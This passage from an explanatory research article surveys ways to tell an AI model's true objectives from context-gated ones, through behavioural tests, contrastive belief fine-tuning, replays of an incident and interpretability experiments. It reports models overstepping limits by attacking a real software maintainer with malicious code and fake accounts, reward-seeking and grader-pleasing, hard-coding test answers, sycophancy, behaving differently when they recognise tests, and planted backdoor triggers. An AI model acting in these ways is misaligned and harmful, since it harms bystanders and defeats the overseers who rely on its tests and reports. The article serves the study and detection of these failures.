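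An agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin as their baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper with a similar test, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first figure alone might suggest that the agent wanted the coin but was only moderately good at getting it. The trained agent kept moving right, past the coin, so the paper suggests that the small difference came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

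This behaviour fitted the proxy "reach the wall" as well as "go right", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell them apart. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them. The agent's actions and its critic's estimates therefore reflected different learned proxies, so testers shouldn't assume that there is a single objective.

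When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. But the researchers knew that position was the feature to vary, and developers of a language model often won't know which feature to vary.

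### What a clean record means

Suppose a model behaves well in $n$ held-out contexts, drawn independently from some collection. If its true failure rate over that collection is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean tests and about one in 100,000 after 300,000.

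Testing can easily miss a rare gate. If a context-gated goal causes a failure in one of every thousand contexts, the model has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The 1% bound is still correct in that case, because the failure rate is 0.1%, but the model has the goal anyway.

The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred prompts made by rewording ten situations may provide little more information than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%. Developers also lose independence if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, because the contexts then influence which model they choose and are no longer held out.

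Most importantly, the bound applies only to contexts sampled in the same way as those tested. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$ after asking for the unknown values. Its prompt contained ten examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so a tester who stopped there would have found no errors in two new kinds of context. But when there were no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" Similarly, testers could have asked any number of ordinary questions without detecting the fine-tuned models that misbehaved only when prompts mentioned the sea or code.

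### Contexts in which rival objectives lead to different actions

Testers can learn more from each test if they first list the objectives that could explain the training behaviour, then look for contexts in which those objectives would lead to different actions. At least three objectives could explain the behaviour of the assistant with two flawed rewards. It could aim to help the user, to satisfy whoever grades it, or to pass tests when coding and agree with people in chat.

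| Context | Help the user | Satisfy the grader | Pass tests in coding, agree in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with good tests | Working code | Working code | Working code |
| Coding task with a test that contradicts the specification | Follow the specification and report the test | Match the test | Match the test |
| Chat in which a user praises their own faulty code, and the user rates the reply | Point out the fault | Agree | Agree |
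| The same chat, but an automatic checker scores the faults found | Point out the fault | Point out the fault | Agree |

Even thousands of tests like the first row would provide no evidence about the objective. The second and third rows separate helping from the other two candidates, and only the last row separates the grader-pleaser from the gated pair. It does so by breaking the usual link between a context and its grader, which also stopped the gate from forming in the earlier example with three weights.

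Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. If the model takes action $a_i$ in context $c_i$, and the tests are independent given the objective, the odds of objective $G$ against rival $H$ are multiplied by

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid G, c_i)}{P(a_i \mid H, c_i)}$$

Suppose a coin-seeking agent would get the moved coin in 95% of CoinRun levels, compared with the baseline of 55.5%. Each coin the agent collects then favours coin-seeking by only 1.7 to 1, while each one it misses counts against coin-seeking by about 9 to 1. Placing the coin where an agent running right never touches it would make each collected coin much stronger evidence of coin-seeking.

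In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which is evidence that it was pursuing colour rather than shape. These two objectives were easy to tell apart because the researchers had thought of both. Testers cannot design a context to expose a rival objective they haven't imagined. The lemma of Friedl and colleagues implies that some rival remains as long as the tests leave out at least one context the agent could recognise.

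### When the objective is known but the beliefs are not

A model that acts surprisingly in a new context could still have the intended objective but different beliefs about what its actions will cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an observer can predict an agent whose objective is known.

They represent the agent's beliefs as a world model, a set of rules about causes and effects. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility $Y$ according to that model, where $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of every action in the original environment. The observer has data on those effects too.

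Then something in the environment changes and fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$. For each action $d$, the observer knows the results in cases where $Z$ already happened to equal $z$. In all other cases, fixing $Z$ could lead to any result, good or bad. When the agent has no further information about the case in front of it, the observer can rule out an action $d^*$ if and only if some other action $d$ satisfies

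$$\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The left side uses the worst-case assumption about the unobserved cases for $d$, and the right side uses the best-case assumption for $d^*$. If no action $d$ satisfies the inequality, then for each alternative, some world model that fits all the data makes $d^*$ at least as good.

Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the original environment, 40% of patients have $Z = 1$, a particular state of blood pressure. Patients who have $Z = 1$ and do well make up 20% of all patients under treatment 0, and 40% under treatment 1. A second drug then sets $Z$ to 1 for everyone. The success rate of treatment 0 could now be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and that of treatment 1 anywhere from 40% to 100%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the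 data exactly, and the system has the same objective in both. In one, treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time, so the system chooses treatment 1. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%, so it chooses treatment 0.

With more relevant data, an observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. For example, if 90% of patients had $Z = 1$ originally, and treatment 1 worked for all of them but treatment 0 for only half, the ranges would be 90–100% for treatment 1 and 45–55% for treatment 0.

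This worst-case result allows every world model that fits the data, however odd, and a language model's beliefs are presumably less arbitrary than that. But it shows that a shared objective is not enough to make behaviour in new contexts predictable. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot establish whether an agent regards its decisions as harmful. Attributing an action to an objective therefore requires some control over what the agent believes.

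### Training in opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have a way to get some of that control. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* studies *reward-seeking*, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. We can't expect cancelling to remove this confounder.

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to put a claim in its prompt. In one evaluation, a user requested a random odd number while a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. A late training checkpoint (a saved version of the model) reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This kind of test can detect reward-seeking but is a poor way to measure it, because a model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tune the model on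 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true. Their method, Contrastive SDF (for "synthetic document finetuning"), has four steps:

1. Choose two features that exclude each other, such as building lists in Python with compact expressions called comprehensions or with for-loops.
2. Write documents implying that the grader rewards comprehensions while another authority prefers for-loops. The other authority is the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.
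3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions rather than for-loops.

Let $c_1$ be how often the first copy, whose documents say that the grader rewards comprehensions, uses them instead of for-loops. Let $c_2$ be the same rate for the second copy, whose documents say the reverse. The measure is

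$$\text{grader gap} = c_1 - c_2$$

For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always uses comprehensions has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

The contrast helps rule out two innocent explanations for why a model might use comprehensions after reading that graders reward them. One is that the model infers that users want them too. When the documents state that the user wants the opposite, serving the user would push the gap below zero. The other is that the documents simply brought comprehensions to mind. Both copies read about both features, so the effect of such a reminder should largely cancel in the subtraction.

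Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to rise from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small and comparatively flat. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders specifically rather than to authorities in general.

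They also tested honesty with an evaluation in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies differed little in honesty at the early checkpoint and a lot at the late one. A second evaluation, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A late checkpoint could therefore do well on an honesty test because it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

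The researchers checked the measure on models whose dispositions they already had reason to know. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack rewards. The grader gap for comprehensions averaged 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5. This difference matched Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had taken up hacking. The toolkit of exploits that Yudelson and Ivanov described in the same two base models would not explain an 86-point gap on a neutral style choice, so Redwood's gpt-oss model had probably learned something more general.

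Højmark and colleagues then trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to favour one authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured authority in all three. This is good evidence that the method can recover a loyalty that was deliberately trained to be broad, but a goal that operates only in some contexts would be harder to find.

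The experiments give strong evidence that a model's behaviour can depend causally on what it believes the grader prefers. They do not show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both. A gap of zero would not rule out other confounders, because an assistant that matched visible tests without thinking about a grader could also have no gap.

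Højmark and colleagues also didn't measure whether the dependence was the same in every context. Developers could check by computing the gap separately for coding and chat. A large gap in both would suggest a shared objective of satisfying graders, while a large gap in only one would suggest a context-gated goal. Small gaps in both would count against reward-seeking, as long as the documents had changed the model's beliefs in both contexts.

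### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-chosen context may fail to represent deployment if the model can tell it is being tested. Shah and colleagues describe two possible systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that pursues something else but knows it will be penalised for showing this. Both would behave identically in training and in any test the second system recognises. In the terms used for the assistant, "being tested" is a context, and a detector for it could gate a goal.

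This affects the $3/n$ bound. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about how it behaves unwatched, so a clean record gives a bound of

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

With 300 tests and $r = 0.43$, the bound rises modestly, from 1% to 1.8%. If $r$ is close to 1, the bound is not useful. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical of deployment, which may well be false if the tests with the greatest temptations are also the easiest to recognise.

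The 43% figure comes from Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports it as the share of transcripts in which a judge, using evidence from inside the model, connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The shares for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. This omission is serious because awareness matters for the bound only if the model would have acted differently without it.

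### Replays of a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to separate beliefs from objectives after a cybersecurity test went wrong in July 2026. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and they had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

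During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated "personas". If it believed this, the problem might have been a mistaken belief rather than an objective that allowed harming strangers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, cut it off where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation.

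After about four such edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not change, and even with 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

The replays make it unlikely that missing information about the maintainer explains the attack. They also show that what Mythos 5 acknowledged when questioned did not determine what it did in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training might generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training information needed to test this. Five of the six other models in the replays also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer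 was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

The model's beliefs still mattered, because it kept finding reasons to regard its targets as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such files too, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task. If they are right, testers can't treat a model's stated beliefs as independent of its objective, and correcting the beliefs may not change the behaviour.

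To find out how common such attacks are, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
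| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two models have the same clean record, but GPT-5.5 seems to have held back mainly because attacking was difficult, so it might attack if that were easier. If the 100 challenges count as independent contexts, a clean record on them only puts an upper bound of about 3% on the attack rate.

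When a model recognises that a set-up is artificial, the results can be distorted in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. A model that suspects a test of its *alignment* may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's more recent models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently say whether the more recent models had better objectives or were better at recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

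Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says its environment is simulated. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated while it was attacking a real person. Good behaviour from a model that recognises the test deserves less weight, because both the intended objective and a gated one would produce it.

### How assessors weigh the evidence

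Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that appears in every context is very unlikely to exist undetected in the company's models. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it argues only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

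Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They considered the Risk Report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

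The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning gives little support to the claim that the models have a clean shared objective, because limited capabilities reduce the harm a bad objective could do whether or not the model has one. That reassurance will also weaken as models improve.

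## Evidence from inside the network

A model that recognises a test can behave well in it for the wrong reasons, and any coding task developers set will look like coding. Interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs, might avoid both problems. Researchers can record a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and overwrite some of them before the computation continues. In principle, they could make a model represent the wrong context without changing its prompt.

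Findings from such work differ greatly in strength. Researchers may be able to read the context or a goal from the model's activations, or they may find that changing the model's internal record of the context changes which goal drives its actions. Only the last finding, which is causal, distinguishes a context-gated goal from a shared one. The context may be readable even when the goal is shared, because an assistant that aims to help in both coding and chat has to register which of the two it is in to help in the right way.

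### What a probe can establish

Researchers usually read information from activations by training a small classifier called a probe. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, a second holds the sum of all three, and a third holds the third number. The output copies only the second unit. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit, yet changing that unit would not affect the answer.

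Trained networks also carry information their tasks don't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties irrelevant to the task, in some tests even properties that the researchers had distributed through the data as random noise. Much of this information came from word representations learned in pretraining. A pretrained language model will therefore almost certainly contain information that reveals whether it is coding or chatting, whatever its objective.

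Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could easily recover the count, but it no longer affected the answer.

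Another difficulty in reading a goal is that a probe needs labelled examples. The earlier model outputs $u + kz$, where $u$ is the evidence, $z$ is the user's view and the cue $k$ is +1 in context A and −1 in context B. Researchers might label its activations in A "siding with the user" and those in B "siding against the user". A probe could learn these labels perfectly just by detecting $k$. It would do equally well on a clean model that outputs $u$ and carries $k$ without using it, so in the training contexts a goal probe and a context probe can be the same classifier.

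### The context-swap experiment

Testing what a network uses requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how much the model's performance drops. Activation patching instead replaces activations with those from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run both and save the activations from the first. Then they rerun the second prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

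The decisive experiment for a context-gated goal would patch the context in the same way:

1. Choose a task for which the intended objective calls for the same action in both contexts, such as telling a user that their code has a fault.
2. Find the activations that carry the context, and save them from a matched prompt in the other context.
3. Run the original prompt with the saved activations in place of its own.
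4. Compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size, and with a swap between two prompts from the same context.

If the assistant has the same objective in coding and chat, it should still point out the fault in the code when it registers the context as "chat". If it instead tries to pass tests in coding and win approval in chat, it should become more likely to praise the code.

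The $u$, $z$, $k$ example gives exact predictions. The table shows how strongly the user's view affects the output when the prompt comes from context A. A value of +1 means the output leans towards the user, and −1 means it leans away.

| Model | Cue left alone | Cue swapped to B | Cue set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, $f = u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatters everywhere, $f = u + z$ | +1 | +1 | +1 |
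| Gated, $f = u + kz$ | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the evidence supports a claim that the user rejects, so $u = 1$ and $z = -1$. In context A, the gated model outputs 0, and swapping the cue raises its output to 2. The clean model outputs 1 both times. No behavioural test in context A alone could distinguish the gated model from the one that flatters everywhere, but the swap does. However, the swap only tests whether an objective is shared across contexts, so the model that flatters everywhere passes it, as does the clean one.

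An objective of satisfying the grader can be the same in every context and still fail the swap, because registering "chat" may change the model's belief about who is grading. Researchers would therefore have to hold that belief fixed, perhaps by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. They would also have to rule out a context-specific habit, for example by blocking the model's usual response after the swap.

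A negative result can be misleading too. If the network computes the product $kz$ early on and merely carries $k$ along afterwards, overwriting $k$ in a later layer does nothing, and a gated model looks clean. Redundancy has a similar effect. Suppose the network keeps $m$ copies of the cue and uses their average. Swapping one copy changes the effect of the user's view from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{2}{m}$$

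With 24 copies this is 0.92, so the output barely moves. Swapping all the copies takes it to −1.

### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a model trained with flawed rewards in several contexts, but parts of it have worked elsewhere. *Context Is King* (2026) gave a language model a set of items with a familiar order and asked which item came next. Some prompts imposed a different order. The researchers then replaced the model's internal representation of the item in question with that of another item. The model always named the item after the new one, using the imposed order if there was one and the familiar order otherwise. The same patched activation therefore led to different answers in different contexts, which is very clean evidence of context-dependent computation, although it concerns an ordering and not a goal.

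Work on models' awareness of being tested is closer to the case that worries developers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained probes to distinguish tests from deployment. The best scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards one side of this distinction, at three layers at once, changed its results on three tasks, including a shift of 7.5 percentage points in how often harmful requests succeeded. Random directions of the same size had none of these effects.

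So a representation of "this is a test" can causally affect how a model treats harmful requests. That is a step towards the causal finding, but a change in the compliance rate doesn't show which goal, if any, produced it.

Changing the prompt is sometimes a better way to alter the registered context than steering the activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to produce a particular marker when a prompt looked like an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, probably because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering the activations was less effective than these sentences. Stronger steering doesn't always help, because large changes can degrade a model's general performance and make the results harder to interpret,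 as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found.

Bakman and colleagues examined the activations of models that had applied good advice from one domain in another, where it did harm. For each domain, they subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model produced misaligned answers more often than adding a random direction did. The directions for gender equality, privacy and physical safety were nearly at right angles. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, Soligo and colleagues (2025) had found that the directions produced by different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. A monitor built to detect one general direction for bad behaviour could therefore miss domain-specific kinds.

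Bakman and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning had moved the model's representation of the training questions. Moving the original model's representation of the *test* questions by the same amount was enough to cause misaligned answers. They call this a shift in context, but it includes everything that fine-tuning changed about the training-question representations, so it does not isolate a change in context.

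In another experiment, they made the training questions' representations less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. The models also learned the training data somewhat less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, which may explain part of the reduction.

### A language agent in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. In the smallest mazes, 7 squares on each side, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in the largest, 15 squares on each side. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This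 suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature, such as the goal usually being on the right.

Adding a key to the maze did change the agent's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent collected the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, pretraining had left a preference that the instructions did not fully override.

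The probes predicted the maze's layout from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a linear probe identified 39.1% in the setting where the neural network did best. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but even in the largest mazes they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

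Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves in the real maze were optimal on its reconstructed map. This supports the idea that many errors came from false beliefs rather than from a lack of interest in the goal. However, some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The reconstructed maps also matched the agent's moves less well overall than the real mazes did, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the maps and about 87% in the mazes.

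The activations also contained plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activations from after, compared with 25% for guessing. For plans of five or more moves, the probe was more accurate with the activations from before the reasoning, but it still got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases.

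The patching experiments were much less successful. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of mazes in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and copied activations from one to the other. In 456 runs that patched a single layer, the model never changed its move. The move did change when they patched all the layers at once, either at the words that describe the maze or at the last word before the answer. Patching the whole description at every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other maze, so its success is little evidence of where the model uses the information. A control patch that should not have changed the move left it unchanged in all 144 cases.

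*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result. A probe could easily detect from the activations how decisive a model was about its action. But adding a direction associated with a different action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. A failed context swap in a language model would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no gate, unless the same method had already changed something known to matter.

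The grid-world study is good evidence that activations contain goal-relevant beliefs and short plans. But the prompt supplied the goal, and the probes decoded where the goal square was, not why the model headed for it. The study also used only one kind of task, so it could not show whether the objective stayed the same in another context.

### Reading goals from weights

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that probes cannot find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

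The failure is evidence that raw weights are hard to read. In a network with a hidden layer, reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and 1,000 examples are few for learning to ignore the order. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a goal-reader trained on the weights of unrelated networks to work on a new one.

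Goals may still leave a readable trace. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuited to the problem. The two tasks used different data, so an observer could presumably have told many of the networks apart by running them on examples from each. The "goals" were also classification tasks, which involved no actions and no outcomes to steer towards. The grid-world probes, by contrast, read activations within a single model, where the meaning of each position stays fixed.

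Some of their conceptual objections apply more widely. A mouse might search for something yellow without representing it as cheese, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies in the environment. It's also unclear whether wanting cheese, wanting this cheese and wanting to stave off hunger count as one goal or several. A context swap partly avoids this problem because researchers don't need to describe the goal completely. They only need to test whether the outcomes the model favours change with the registered context.

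### Gates made from existing parts

A context-gated goal does not necessarily have its own machinery. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and another sequence makes them switch to German. The researchers used patching to find the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that mattered most for the trigger, and did the same for ordinary French or German text.

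The two sets of heads overlapped in all three model sizes. They shared three to six heads out of ten, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set) between 0.18 and 0.43. Random sets would score below 0.01. The trigger mostly seems to activate components that the model already uses to choose a language. If context-gated goals work similarly, a search for an unusual extra component could fail, and removing the components involved could damage ordinary behaviour.

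A probe for the triggered behaviour might also fail. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the Latin words into a signal at the last position in the text, and most of the conversion of that signal to French happens in the last layer. For about ten layers in between, probes trained on normal French and English classified the text as English. Yet corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, though it also impaired the model in other ways.

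Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the direction that usually separates French from English. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the causal effect, because that direction was poorly defined in the layers concerned. Even if they are wrong about the angle, a probe for flattery might find nothing in the middle layers of a network that is about to flatter.

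*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports internal features shared by several kinds of trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Qwen3-8B, five features became much more or less active under at least two of three triggers. These features also affected triggers that were not used to select them. One such trigger made the model give dangerous advice only when the prompt named a certain country. Suppressing one feature cut this behaviour by 81%, and strengthening another produced it in 78% of prompts without the trigger.

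This is the right kind of causal evidence, and it comes from a behaviour that depends on context. But the researchers implanted the triggers themselves, and the shared features had much less effect on a behaviour implanted by editing the weights directly. The outcome they studied was also a kind of answer rather than a goal pursued over several steps.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Developers often don't know which behaviour or context to test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench* to measure how well auditing tools work in this situation. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or hard-coding answers to tests. The researchers created each behaviour in four ways, teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then using either a weaker or a stronger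 method to train the model not to confess.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows its success rates with ordinary chat alone and with some of the additional tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
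| The target writes the *user's* messages, in varied situations | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the network's internals. Tools that did were useful mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

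The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on example conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. None of the models learned its main behaviour from a flawed reward, so it's hard to know which group an assistant trained on coding and chat would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually.

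One of the 14 behaviours is clearly context-gated. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this, and none of the tools for examining the network's internals helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. Once the investigator knew this context, ordinary questions were enough to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

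Finding relevant information inside a model was often not enough to identify its behaviour. In a model that hard-coded answers to tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hard-coding.

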